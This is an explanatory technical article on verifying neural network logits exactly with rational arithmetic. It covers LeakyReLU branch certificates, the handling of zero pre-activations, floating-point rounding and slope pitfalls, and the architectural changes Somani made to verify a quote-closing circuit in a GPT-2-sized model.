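# Exact verification of neural network logits with LeakyReLU branches and rational arithmetic

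## What it means to verify a network's logits exactly

Exact logit verification checks a claim about a neural network by computing the network's output scores, called logits, without rounding. A neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose constants, the weights and biases, come from training. Computers normally evaluate this formula in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a fixed number of digits. For a restricted class of networks, a computer can instead evaluate the formula using fractions of whole numbers. This gives the formula's exact value, just as 1/2 is the exact value of 1/3 + 1/6.

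The method belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove properties of programs rather than test them on a sample of inputs. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) applied the method, under the name "folded exact verification", to a small part of a language model about the size of GPT-2.

### Logits and margins

A logit is the score that a network gives to one possible output before the scores are converted to probabilities. A language model has one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The conversion preserves the order of the scores, so the token with the largest logit is also the most probable. We can therefore verify which token is most probable by comparing logits alone. This avoids the exponentials used in the conversion, which turn nonzero fractions into irrational numbers.

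Most claims worth checking concern only a few outputs. For example, if a prompt contains an opening quotation mark, only two logits, called the candidate logits, determine whether the model would close it with a single or a double quote.

The margin is the logit of the chosen output minus the logit of a competitor. If the double quote has a logit of 2.5 and the single quote has 2.3, the double quote's margin is 0.2. There is one margin for each competitor, and the chosen output wins if all of them are positive. Because subtraction is linear, a verifier can add it to the network as one more layer and analyze the margins directly.

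Papers differ on whether a property holds when there is a tie, meaning a margin of zero. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) requires a strictly positive margin and counts an input with margin zero as a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) accepts a margin of zero. The choice hardly matters in floating point, because a true tie can't be distinguished from a tiny positive margin that was rounded to zero. Exact arithmetic can distinguish the two, so a verification claim should include its rule for ties.

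### Affine maps and LeakyReLU

An affine map multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. With one input and one output, it is the line wx + b. With many inputs and outputs, it is Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases.

Stacking affine maps on top of each other gains nothing, because the composition of two of them is a third. Networks therefore place a non-linear function, the activation function, after each affine map except, usually, the last. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, write one layer as

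x_i = act_i(W_i x_{i−1} + b_i)

where x_{i−1} holds the values that come out of the previous layer. For a single neuron, the number inside the brackets is its pre-activation: the weighted sum plus bias, before the activation function touches it. The usual letter for it is z.

LeakyReLU is an activation function with two rules:

- if z is at least 0, return z;
- if z is negative, return αz, where the slope α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

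Each rule is a branch. The graph consists of two straight half-lines that meet at the origin, and the bend there is the only non-linear thing about it. Once the sign of z is known, the neuron either passes z along unchanged or multiplies it by a constant, and both of those are affine operations. The method depends on this. It would not work with GELU, the smoothly curved activation function of the original GPT-2, which Somani replaced with LeakyReLU for that reason among others. (Antal and colleagues file z = 0 under the second rule where Somani files it under the first. Both rules return 0 there, so the function is the same.)

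### Why a forward pass is not a proof

A forward pass runs the network once on an input, computing layer by layer to produce the logits. If the double quote scores higher, the network usually does favour it, because most margins are far larger than the rounding error. But a forward pass doesn't guarantee that the error is small, and even a short sum can have a large one.

Single precision, a common 32-bit number format, stores 24 significant binary digits. That suffices for every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216. From there to 2^25 it holds only even numbers. The number 2^24 + 1 falls halfway between two numbers that the format can store, and the standard rounding rule sends it down to 2^24. Now compute 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right:

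- 2^24 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216;
- 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 = 0.

The true answer is 1. If the machine does the subtraction first, it gets 2^24 − 2^24 = 0 and then 0 + 1 = 1, which is correct. So the same three numbers give different totals depending on the order of the additions. If this sum were one candidate's logit and the other candidate's logit were 1/2, the first candidate would rank higher when the machine subtracted first and lower when it used the earlier order.

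Using more digits doesn't eliminate the rounding error, but it does move it to larger numbers. Szász and colleagues point out that double precision computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 correctly, but their matching example for double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, still gives 0 when the machine rounds downward.

Only the sizes in the example are extreme. A pre-activation in a language model is a sum of hundreds of products, and the order in which they are added depends on the hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that different types of graphics processor use different orders and so compute different logits from the same model and prompt. When two candidates are nearly tied, this can change which one wins.

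With fractions whose numerators and denominators are integers of unlimited size, every addition and multiplication is exact, and the order in which terms are added or multiplied doesn't affect the result.

The fractions describe the exported network, meaning the stored weights and biases taken as exact numbers together with the rules for combining them. They do not describe a particular run on a particular chip, and this limits everything that follows. Somani states that the proofs concern the exact exported circuit and not "bit-for-bit PyTorch floating-point execution" (PyTorch is the software library that runs the model). Szász and colleagues also distinguish a theoretical network from a deployed one, and they regard the deployed one as the proper target of verification.

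### Sound and complete

A verifier is a procedure that takes a claim about a network and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "true" for a false claim. It is complete if it can prove every true claim in its scope.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues give an example that is complete but not sound, a verifier that searches for an input that breaks the claim and returns "true" if it finds none. It confirms every true claim, because no such input exists, but it can also confirm a false claim if the search misses the input that breaks it.

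Exact verification can take a lot of computation in the setting that most verification research studies. A problem in this setting consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs, and a set of outputs that would violate the desired property, as in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). A permitted input that produces one of those outputs is a counterexample, and the property holds if there is none. The permitted inputs usually fill a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given image. Over such a region, a neuron's pre-activation can be positive for some inputs and negative for others. The exact algorithm that Antal and colleagues extend to LeakyReLU then has to split the region in two and follow both parts, and the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For ReLU, which returns 0 for negative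 inputs, complete verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

For a single input, each pre-activation is one number with one sign, so no such splitting occurs. This makes exact verification of logits feasible for a network of any size, but it also limits the claims to that input.

### The task and the four steps

The task starts from a declared domain: a fixed, listed set of inputs to which the claim is limited. For each input on the list, the verifier has to find the exact candidate logits of the exported network and decide which is largest. In Somani's notation, D is the domain, T the set of candidate tokens and F_t(x) the logit that network F gives to token t on input x. The decision is

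d_T(F, x) = the t in T for which F_t(x) is largest.

A typical claim is that this decision matches the output of a simple reference program on every x in D. A single x where they differ refutes the claim.

The method has four steps.

1. **Fractions.** Write every weight, bias, slope and input value as a fraction. Nothing is lost in doing so, because a finite floating-point number already is a fraction.
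2. **Signs.** Compute each pre-activation exactly and look at its sign. The sign selects the branch.
3. **Substitution.** Replace each LeakyReLU by its selected branch, "keep z" or "multiply z by α", and simplify. Only additions and multiplications of known fractions remain, and they collapse into one fraction per candidate logit. This collapse is the folding in the method's name.
4. **Comparison.** Subtract the candidate logits from one another and read the signs of the margins.

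In a network with several layers, the second and third steps alternate, since each layer's pre-activations depend on the previous layer's activations. The procedure uses no search or estimation. It computes the logits exactly, so it is sound and complete for determining which candidate logit is largest on a listed input.

When the domain is a finite list, running the network on every entry can be enough. In an earlier experiment on two toy tasks with 128 inputs each, Somani treats plain enumeration as sufficient to show that the circuit and reference program agree, and counts the formal check of that agreement mainly as a test of the extraction and encoding. Exact enumeration also removes the rounding and produces a formula. One quantity in that formula can stay a variable, so a single calculation covers infinitely many small disturbances of the network's internal state, which no list of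 runs could cover.

### Where the method comes from

Neel Somani, an independent researcher, published *Towards Verifiable Transformers* in May 2026 and revised it in July. Section 2.5 of the revised paper describes folded exact verification, and Appendix F argues for its soundness. In an earlier version, Somani judged direct verification at GPT-2 scale intractable with the encodings then available. In the July version, he writes that "we must build the object we can verify", and he achieves verification at that scale by changing the object being verified.

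A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Attention heads then move information between positions in the text, and blocks called MLPs process each position separately with an affine map, an activation function, and another affine map. A circuit is a subset of these parts and their connections that carries out one narrow task. A program head, Somani's replacement for an ordinary attention head, uses a fixed rule about token identities and positions, rather than learned weights, to determine which earlier positions to read.

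Somani's circuit runs from the embedding through the model's first MLP to one program head, which carries information from the positions its rule selects to the position where the closing quote is due. The model's last affine map then turns the result into logits for the two candidates, a single closing quote and a double one.

The circuit passed every check on the declared domain, a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. It is part of a GPT-2-sized variant that Somani trained with different components and then altered further, so the verification does not cover OpenAI's GPT-2.

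### A small example network

The circuit is too large to follow by hand, so the network below has only two inputs, three LeakyReLU neurons and two outputs.

The input is x = (x1, x2) = (1/2, 1/4), and the slope is α = 1/10. The three pre-activations are

z1 = x1 − x2

z2 = x2 − x1

z3 = x1 − 2·x2

LeakyReLU turns them into the activations a1, a2 and a3: each a equals its z if z is at least 0, and z/10 if z is negative. The last affine map gives two candidate logits, A and B:

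A = 2·a1 + a2 + 3·a3

B = a1 − 2·a2 + a3 + 1/10

All the constants are defined as exact fractions, including the two tenths (the slope and the bias in B), which binary floating point could store only approximately. The declared domain contains only the input (1/2, 1/4), and the task is to determine whether A or B is larger there, and by how much.

Three neurons with two branches each give eight combinations of branches in principle. Some of these never occur, because z2 is always −z1 and so the two can't both be positive or both be negative. A verifier working over a whole region of inputs would have to determine which combinations occur, whereas at a single input the signs of z1, z2 and z3 determine the combination.

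## Which networks can be evaluated in exact fractions

The example network needs only addition, multiplication and a check of each pre-activation's sign, so every number in it is a fraction. An ordinary transformer also uses softmax, LayerNorm and GELU, whose outputs cannot be expressed with fractions alone. To verify a circuit in a GPT-2-sized model, Somani had to replace all three and convert the stored weights to fractions.

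### Operations that keep fractions as fractions

Adding, subtracting or multiplying two fractions gives a fraction, and so does dividing by any fraction except zero. Affine maps need only addition and multiplication. A computer can also compare two fractions a/b and c/d with positive denominators exactly, by comparing the whole numbers ad and bc. This allows exact evaluation of maximum, minimum and any rule that selects a value by a threshold. LeakyReLU compares z with 0 and multiplies it by α if it is negative, so for a fraction z it returns a fraction whenever α is a fraction.

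Sparsemax, which Somani uses in place of softmax, also belongs on the list, though this is less obvious. An attention head gives a score to each position it can read, and it has to turn the scores into weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Among all such lists of weights, sparsemax returns the one closest to the scores in ordinary Euclidean distance. To compute it, subtract one number τ from every score and replace negative results with 0, choosing τ so that the remainders add up to 1. If the k largest scores stay positive, then

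τ = (sum of the k largest scores − 1) / k

and k is the largest number for which the k-th score still exceeds the resulting τ.

For the scores 1/2, 1/4 and −1, k = 3 would give τ = −5/12, which is ruled out because the third score is below it. With k = 2, τ is (3/4 − 1)/2 = −1/8, which gives the weights 5/8, 3/8 and 0. The calculation uses only sorting, addition and division by a whole number.

### Why softmax, LayerNorm and GELU are excluded

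When the scores are fractions, softmax produces fractions only if all the scores are equal. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, and e raised to any fraction other than 0 is irrational. For the two scores 1/2 and 1/4, the first weight is 1/(1 + e^(−1/4)), about 0.562. If that weight were a fraction, e^(−1/4) would be one too. The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem extends this result to longer lists of scores.

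LayerNorm rescales a vector before the next component reads it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write it as

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the vector's entries, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The divisor σ is the square root of the entries' variance plus a small constant ε. Only this square root causes trouble. The root of a fraction in lowest terms is itself a fraction only if the numerator and denominator are both perfect squares. The vector (0, 1, 2) has variance 2/3, so even without ε its σ is irrational.

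A computer can calculate exactly with square roots by keeping them as symbols. But each new root can double the number of fractions needed to write a value, and a transformer takes a square root at every position in every normalization layer.

GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. No finite sequence of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons computes this function exactly. GPT-2 uses an approximation based on the hyperbolic tangent, which also requires an exponential.

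### Query-key products are a different obstacle

An attention head scores an earlier position by using learned matrices to turn the vector at the current position into a "query" and the vector at the earlier one into a "key", then taking their dot product. Both vectors depend on the input, so when the input is a variable, the score can contain products of variables. For example, if the query is 2·x1 and the key is 3·x2, the score is 6·x1·x2, which is not affine whichever branches are chosen. The head then multiplies its weights by vectors called "values", and because both depend on the input, the result is generally not affine either.

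Replacing softmax doesn't remove these products. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) studies transformers with sparsemax attention, but finding the largest disturbance such a network withstands still involved quadratic constraints. Somani also identifies the query-key products, on vectors with 768 entries, as the bottleneck that remained after LayerNorm was removed.

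At one fixed input, though, the products are ordinary numbers. For x = (1/2, 1/4), the score above is 6 · 1/2 · 1/4 = 3/4. A transformer with sparsemax, LeakyReLU and no LayerNorm could therefore keep its learned attention and still have exact logits on every listed prompt, although the fractions might become very long. This is a deduction from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. Query-key products don't prevent exact evaluation at a fixed input, as irrational functions can.

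| Operation | Does it turn fractions into fractions? | Is it affine in a variable input once the branches are fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map | yes | yes |
| LeakyReLU with a rational slope | yes | yes |
| Sparsemax, applied to scores | yes | yes |
| Query-key product | yes | no |
| Attention weights times values | yes | no |
| Softmax | no | no |
| LayerNorm | no | no |
| GELU | no | no |

### What the replacements cost in model quality

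Somani trained several GPT-2-sized variants on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and compared their losses. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better.

| Variant | OpenWebText loss |
|---|---|
| Baseline with softmax, GELU and LayerNorm | 3.1340 |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 |
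| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, LayerNorm removed after training | 3.2056 |
| BandNorm in place of LayerNorm | 3.3180 |

Sparsemax accounts for most of the increase in loss, and LeakyReLU adds nothing measurable. The norm-free model's loss is 0.0716 higher than the baseline's in total, which means it gives the correct next token about 7% less probability on a geometric average. Somani also designed a piecewise-linear normalization, BandNorm, and trained it from scratch. It raised the loss far more, and at small scale the verifier sometimes returned "unknown", so he removed normalization altogether.

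### Removing LayerNorm

LayerNorm computes σ separately for each vector. The removal method from Baroni and colleagues replaces it with a fixed number, the average σ over the tokens in a batch at the moment of replacement. The remaining operations are subtracting a mean, multiplying by constants and adding constants, all of which are affine.

Replacing σ with a fixed divisor in every LayerNorm at once damages the model irreparably. Baroni and colleagues therefore replace one LayerNorm and fine-tune until the loss settles before replacing the next. They start with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, then replace those in the attention heads and finally the one before the logits. They also add a penalty to the training loss when σ differs between positions, because a fixed divisor approximates σ well only when σ varies little.

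Removing LayerNorm worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On OpenWebText, the resulting models had losses 0.014 to 0.067 higher than models fine-tuned for the same number of steps with LayerNorm. On the Pile, another text collection, the largest model without LayerNorm had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130, almost entirely because of a few sequences on which it was extremely overconfident. The models without LayerNorm still contain softmax and GELU, so they still can't be evaluated in exact fractions.

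Somani applied the method to his sparsemax and LeakyReLU model. He trained it for 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens, and had replaced all 25 LayerNorms with fixed affine maps by step 3,400. The remaining steps let the model adjust. The fixed divisors ranged from about 0.031 in early layers to 0.303 near the output, so a single divisor would have fit the whole network poorly.

Somani's model had a loss only 0.0087 higher than the LayerNorm model he started from. But that comparison probably understates the harm from removing LayerNorm, since the starting model did not get the 5,000 extra training steps. In Baroni and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.0797, which was better than the original GPT-2's 3.1006 but worse than the 3.0126 of a control that kept LayerNorm through the same fine-tuning. Extra training may have helped Somani's model less,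 since it had already trained on OpenWebText. He is cautious about its improvement on a second text collection, WikiText-103, because the result comes from one run and may partly reflect the additional training.

Once a normalization is affine, it can merge with the affine map that follows it. If that map has weights W and bias b, and s is the fixed divisor, then

W(γ ⊙ (x − μ)/s + β) + b = W′x + b′

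W′ = W · diag(γ) · C / s

b′ = Wβ + b

where diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal, and C is the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector. The normalization disappears as a separate step.

When Somani first compared the model before and after merging, the outputs seemed to differ a lot because of rounding in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. The two versions are algebraically equal, but they do their operations in a different order and so round differently. He repeated the merge in double precision and the comparison in single precision. The largest difference in any logit was then 0.0000658, and the top-ranked token was always the same. Merging in floating point still rounds the new weights slightly, so an exact proof about the merged network applies to those rounded weights and holds only approximately for the unmerged network.

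### Program heads and calibration

The quote-closing circuit initially used two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). For each one, Somani searched for a rule on token identities and positions that could replace the head's queries and keys, turning it into a program head. He accepted a rule only if the circuit then chose the right quote on all 1,280 prompts. A program head keeps the learned linear maps that determine what it takes from the positions it reads and what it passes on. The rule's selection is constant for a given prompt, so the whole head is linear.

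The full model with the new program heads installed still made 23 errors on the 1,280 prompts. Retraining the whole model eventually fixed them, but Somani then found that he could delete both program heads without changing any decisions, because other parts of the network were producing the correct decisions. Those parts could mostly do this before any heads were replaced, since deleting the two original heads from the norm-free model left 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correct.

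He therefore calibrated only the program heads and froze every other parameter. He recorded hashes, short fingerprints computed from the data, before and after training to confirm that nothing else had changed. Everything trainable acts only through the program heads, so deleting them restores exactly the network that existed before calibration, with the same 1,256 correct decisions. Calibration cannot have created a new way for the rest of the network to bypass the heads, although the one that existed before calibration remains.

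Somani tried three increasingly flexible versions: one adjustable gain per head, a separate gain for each channel, and full retraining of the heads' linear maps. All three got all 1,280 decisions right, both in the full model and in the circuit alone. He kept the last version, whose perplexity (e raised to the loss) was 25.57, compared with 24.67 for the norm-free model before he added the heads. When he extracted the circuit again, head 9.0 was unnecessary and only 7.11 remained.

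The finished circuit contains no sparsemax. Judging by GPT-2's layout, only three of the 25 removed LayerNorms lie on the circuit's path, the ones before the first MLP, head 7.11 and the logits. Evaluating the circuit exactly therefore didn't depend on most of the changes to the surrounding model. Somani suggests that the approach may also work inside an ordinary model trained with softmax, because the verifier never has to encode the frozen rest of the model, but he has not tested this.

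### Turning a stored number into a fraction

Float32 is another name for single precision, PyTorch's default format. Besides its 24 significant binary digits, called the significand, it stores a sign and an exponent. If we read the significand as a whole number m, the stored value is

±m × 2^e

where e is a whole number. When e is negative, this is m divided by a power of two, which makes it a dyadic rational. BF16 and the 8-bit formats work the same way with fewer digits.

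Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, use the float32 value 15.00000286102294921875 in an example. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2^−20 apart, so the conversion multiplies by 2^20:

15.00000286102294921875 × 2^20 = 15,728,643

The value is exactly 15,728,643/2^20, with m = 15,728,643 and e = −20.

The SoftSign activation function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but its computed value can decrease in float32. At 15 it returns 0.9375, and at a slightly larger number it returns about 0.93749994. Exact fractions give 15,728,643/16,777,219 for the second result, which is correctly larger than 15/16.

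Sums and products of dyadic rationals (fractions whose denominator is a power of two) are also dyadic. If the weights, biases and slope all come from floating-point numbers, affine maps and LeakyReLU therefore produce only dyadic rationals, though the denominators grow from layer to layer. Sparsemax can produce other fractions, for instance when it divides by k = 3.

Float32 reserves some bit patterns for plus and minus infinity and for NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). No fraction equals any of these, so the export has to stop if it finds one among the weights. Manino and colleagues' printed test program for SoftSign similarly excludes them before it compares anything. Float32 also has two zeros, +0 and −0, and both become the fraction 0. Dividing 1 by +0 gives plus infinity and dividing 1 by −0 gives minus infinity, but affine maps and LeakyReLU never divide by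 a computed value.

### The slope has more than one exact value

A programmer who writes a slope of 0.01, PyTorch's default for LeakyReLU, probably means 1/100. No binary floating-point format can store 1/100 exactly, because 100 is not a power of two. Multiplying 0.01 by 2^30 gives 10,737,418.24, and float32 keeps the nearest whole number as its significand. The stored slope is therefore 10,737,418/2^30, about 2 parts in 100 million smaller than 1/100. Double precision stores 5,764,607,523,034,235/2^59, which is slightly larger than 1/100.

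The difference is tiny, but it can change the result of a close comparison. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −1, so LeakyReLU returns −α. Let candidate A's logit be −100 times that output, or 100α, and candidate B's logit be 1.

| Slope α | Logit of A minus logit of B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0 | tie |
| float32 value of 0.01 | −24/2^30 | B wins |
| double-precision value of 0.01 | 12/2^59 | A wins |

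All three results are exact, and each is correct for the network with that slope. Whoever exports a network therefore has to state which slope the proof uses. It is easy to pick the wrong one by accident in Python, where Fraction("0.01") creates 1/100 but Fraction(0.01), without the quotation marks, creates the double-precision value. PyTorch holds the slope in double precision and converts it to float32 when the layer runs in that format, so the slope in the model's settings can differ from the one the running network multiplies by.

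Somani's paper gives the slope only as the symbol α, so anyone repeating the proofs has to take its exact value from the exported circuit.

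## Choosing the LeakyReLU branch by sign, and the case of zero

Once every weight, bias and slope is a fraction, the only decision left at each neuron is whether LeakyReLU keeps the pre-activation z or multiplies it by α. It keeps z if z is positive and multiplies it by α if z is negative. If z is zero, both branches give zero, so either choice is correct.

### The procedure

The verifier starts from the input values, written as fractions, and goes through the layers in order. In each layer it takes four steps:

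1. Compute every pre-activation z as a fraction, using the weights, the biases and the exact values from the previous layer.
2. Read the sign of z. If the denominator is positive, this is the sign of the numerator.
3. Set the activation a to z if z is positive, to αz if z is negative, and to 0 if z is zero.
4. Pass the activations on to the next layer.

The last affine map has no activation function after it, so its outputs are the logits.

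In the example network, the input is (1/2, 1/4) and α is 1/10. The three neurons happen to cover all three cases:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Sign | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z1 = 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 | positive | a1 = 1/4 |
| 2 | z2 = 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4 | negative | a2 = −1/40 |
| 3 | z3 = 1/2 − 2 · 1/4 = 0 | zero | a3 = 0 |

The conversion to fractions has to come before the arithmetic. If a program computes z in floating point and then converts the result, the fraction exactly represents a rounded number, which may have the wrong sign. Somani's soundness appendix states that "Each LeakyReLU preactivation is converted to a rational number", which could describe either order. However, the main text describes certifying the signs in exact rational arithmetic, which rules out converting after a floating-point computation.

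The chosen branches can also be written as a matrix. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, does this for ReLU with a diagonal matrix D that has a 1 for each neuron that keeps its z and a 0 for each neuron that returns zero. For LeakyReLU, the 0 becomes α, and a layer with input x computes

a = D(Wx + b)

Once D is fixed, this is an affine map. In the example, D has 1, 1/10 and either 1 or 1/10 on its diagonal.

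Somani's circuit has LeakyReLUs only in the first MLP, so the procedure makes one round of sign choices per prompt. That round is still large. An older encoding of the same circuit, which keeps every intermediate value as a separate variable, has 9,216 LeakyReLU constraints for one input.

### Why the values are exact

A sign certificate is a list with one entry per neuron, either "keep" or "multiply". To check it, a program evaluates the network in fractions, follows the listed branches, and accepts the certificate if two conditions hold:

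- z ≥ 0 at every neuron with the entry "keep";
- z ≤ 0 at every neuron with the entry "multiply".

If the checker accepts, every value it computed is the exact value in the exported network. The proof is by induction over the layers.

**First layer.** The checker and the network start from the same input fractions.

**Each further step.** Suppose the values entering a layer are exact. The affine map only adds and multiplies fractions, so each z that the checker computes is the network's own pre-activation. There are then three cases:

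- The entry is "keep" and z ≥ 0. LeakyReLU returns z by definition, and the checker also uses z.
- The entry is "multiply" and z < 0. LeakyReLU returns αz, and the checker also uses αz.
- The entry is "multiply" and z = 0. LeakyReLU returns 0, and the checker uses α · 0 = 0.

The activations leaving the layer are therefore exact. Repeating the step up to the last affine map shows that the logits are exact too.

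This proves soundness. The procedure is also complete. Every fraction is at least 0 or at most 0, so each neuron has at least one acceptable entry, and the verifier never has to return "unknown" because of a sign.

A checker could also evaluate the whole network before checking the signs. A wrong entry in an early layer would then corrupt the pre-activations in later layers, and some of the later sign checks might pass or fail because of these incorrect values. The checker would still reject the certificate, because in the earliest layer with a wrong entry, all incoming values are correct, so z is correct and its sign contradicts the entry.

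The proof covers the procedure, but an implementation can still have bugs. Somani tested for these by comparing the folded calculation with the older encoding on eight prompts, and the two agreed exactly.

### Both branches are right at zero

At z = 0, the "keep" and "multiply" branches both give 0, since α · 0 = 0. Later layers receive only this value, so the recorded branch cannot affect any later pre-activation or logit. If k neurons have a pre-activation of exactly zero, there are 2^k valid certificates for that input, and all lead to the same logits.

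The example has one such neuron, so it has two valid certificates, (keep, multiply, keep) and (keep, multiply, multiply). A checker rejects the other six combinations because each has a wrong entry for neuron 1 or neuron 2.

This is why Antal and colleagues could use both conventions in their 2023 paper without harm. The definition puts zero under "multiply", but the algorithm puts it under "keep" by separating negative values from non-negative ones. The journal version, *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025), puts zero under "keep" in both the definition and the algorithm. Somani allows the certificate to record either branch for zero.

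The checker's two conditions, z ≥ 0 for "keep" and z ≤ 0 for "multiply", both include zero. Replacing them with z > 0 and z < 0 would make the checker incomplete without any benefit. It would still be sound, but it would reject every certificate for the example network, because z = 0 at neuron 3.

A third option is to assign zero to one side, for instance by accepting "keep" for z ≥ 0 and "multiply" only for z < 0. Every input then has exactly one valid certificate. This works if the program that writes the certificates follows the same convention and computes signs exactly, but it can easily fail if that program uses floating point. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 1/10 + 2/10 − 3/10, which is zero. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 gives about 5.6 × 10^−17, so the program writes "keep". The negated sum, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2, should also be zero but gives about −2.8 × 10^−17, so the program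 writes "multiply". With overlapping conditions, the checker correctly accepts either entry.

### Closed case splits in other verifiers

Verifiers that handle whole regions of inputs use the same overlap. For a ReLU with pre-activation z and output a, Gokavarapu writes the two cases as

(z ≤ 0 and a = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and a = z)

and proves that two different combinations of branches meet only where every pre-activation on which they differ is zero. For LeakyReLU, the first case changes to a = αz:

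(z ≤ 0 and a = αz) or (z ≥ 0 and a = z)

Marabou, a widely used open-source verifier, implements such splits by changing bounds on variables. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, explain the method for a maximum of two quantities. It carries over to LeakyReLU because LeakyReLU(z) is the larger of z and αz. Define two extra variables,

p = a − z

q = a − αz

and require both to be at least 0. The "keep" case then consists of adding the bound p ≤ 0, which forces a = z. The "multiply" case consists of adding q ≤ 0, which forces a = αz. When z = 0, both p and q are 0, so the point belongs to both cases. The solver never has to add an equation during the search, and Wu and colleagues report that this cut the runtime of Marabou's linear solver by more than half.

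A verifier that splits a problem this way needs cases that cover every possibility. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, prove that Marabou's ReLU splits do. They first divide the possibilities into z < 0 and z ≥ 0, which don't overlap, and then show that each part lies within the closed bounds of one case. The cases themselves overlap at zero, so a counterexample with z = 0 would harmlessly appear in both. If there were a gap at zero instead, the verifier could miss that counterexample and report a false property as proved.

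Closed conditions are also practical because Marabou solves a linear program inside each case, and linear programs normally use ≤ and ≥. Under the strict condition z < 0, for example, z has no largest value. The slides *Verification of Neural Networks* list Marabou among the tools that do not support strict constraints.

Replacing a strict inequality with a closed one can leave some cases unchecked. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, the claim is that a margin m never becomes negative. The certificate of impossibility needs closed inequalities, so Gokavarapu replaces m < 0 with the stronger condition m ≤ −1/12. Ruling out this condition does not rule out values between −1/12 and 0, which need a separate certificate. The LeakyReLU branches do not have this problem, because both can include zero, where their formulas agree.

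### Slopes and gradients do depend on the choice

At zero, both branches output zero, but "keep" has slope 1 and "multiply" has slope α. Anything that depends on how the network responds to a change in its input can therefore depend on which branch the certificate records.

In the example, setting x1 = 1/2 + t and leaving x2 at 1/4 gives z3 = t. If the certificate records "keep" for neuron 3, folding gives a3 = t, which is correct for t ≥ 0. But at t = −1/10, the true activation is −1/100, while the formula gives −1/10. A certificate that records the other branch gives a3 = t/10, which is correct for t ≤ 0 and wrong for t > 0.

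The same thing happens to the gradient of a logit. Logit A is 2·a1 + a2 + 3·a3, and its rate of change with respect to x1 is

2 − 1/10 + 3 = 49/10 with "keep" for neuron 3

2 − 1/10 + 3/10 = 11/5 with "multiply" for neuron 3

The first number is correct for a small increase in x1, and the second for a small decrease. A has no ordinary derivative at this point, so a single gradient read from the folded network depends on an arbitrary entry in the certificate, even though the value of A is exact.

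### The choice of slope at zero can affect training

Training a network requires derivatives, so training software must pick a slope at zero. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, studied how much this choice matters for ReLU, whose slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive inputs. They show that in exact real arithmetic, with randomly chosen starting weights and step size, training has probability 1 of never reaching a point where the choice matters.

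In floating-point arithmetic, the slope chosen at zero can affect training. In one experiment, two copies of a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same sequence of training examples. One copy used slope 0 at zero and the other used slope 1. Their weights stayed identical until step 65, when a pre-activation came out as exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The summed difference between the two sets of weights then jumped from zero to more than 1. The difference disappeared when the experiment was repeated in 64-bit arithmetic.

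To see how common this was, they drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a small network and ran all of MNIST through each one in mini-batches, the groups of examples that training software processes together.

| Precision | Weight sets where the slope at zero changed some gradient | Mini-batches where it changed the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0% |

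Changes were rare but large. In the affected mini-batches at 32 bits, the median difference between the two gradients was 25 times the size of the gradient computed with slope 0. For an image classifier without batch normalization (a standard technique that rescales values during training), test accuracy fell when the slope at zero differed from 0 by more than about 0.1. Adding batch normalization removed this effect, and the Adam training algorithm reduced it.

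With LeakyReLU, the natural choices for the slope at zero are α and 1 rather than 0 and 1, so these measurements don't carry over directly. Because verification begins after training, the choice of slope may have influenced the weights the verifier receives, but it doesn't affect the logits those weights produce.

### How often exact zeros occur

Bertoin and colleagues counted zeros among computed pre-activations, and only those that changed a gradient, so their figures are not rates of exact zeros. Rounding can make a computed pre-activation zero when the true sum is slightly positive or negative. Exact arithmetic removes these zeros.

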